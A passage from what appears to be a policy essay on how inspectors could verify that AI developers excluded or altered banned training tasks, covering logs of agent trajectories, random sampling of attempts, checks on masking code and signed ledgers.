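Inspectors would have to check that the developer had excluded or altered the tasks. Scher proposes that developers log their training data and let inspectors review it. He says methods for proving which data went into a model need more research before anyone can use them, and that improvements in data may be hard to define and classify in an agreement. As possible solutions, he suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may generate it, or the subjects it covers.

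A limit on AI-generated data wouldn't help here, because the agent generates the trajectories it learns from. A limit on subjects is closer to an exclusion rule, but it wouldn't exclude the flow task, which is about water.

How much an inspector needs to see depends on how the developer altered the task. If the developer supplied a surrogate, fixed the script or removed libraries, the inspector can start with the environment's files. The inspector can see domain scoring in the verifier's code. Masking leaves no trace in the environment, so the inspector needs the training code and a record of which tokens the developer masked. Scher separately suggests that developers submit the code for training runs on monitored chips. Reviewers of that code could also check the masking.

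When a task lets the agent choose its method, the inspector needs the trajectories, because only they show whether the agent trained a network. The log has to cover every attempt used in training and include the commands, their output and the files the agent wrote, even those it later deleted.

Storing all this is easy. A million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, at four bytes a token, take up 200 gigabytes. Inspectors could also read a random sample. If a fraction f of the attempts broke the rule, a sample of n would miss all of them with probability

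(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of attempts broke the rule, someone who read 300 of them would have a 95% chance of encountering at least one violation. If 0.1% did, they would have to read about 3,000 for the same chance.

The sample is only useful if the log is complete. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's software code, which auditors could check later. A similar ledger of trajectories would stop a developer from rewriting a logged attempt, but not from leaving one out. To detect omissions, inspectors would need proof that the logged attempts account for the finished weights, and methods for proving this aren't ready yet. Until they are, inspectors would have to rely on auditors inside the company and on employees willing to report omissions.
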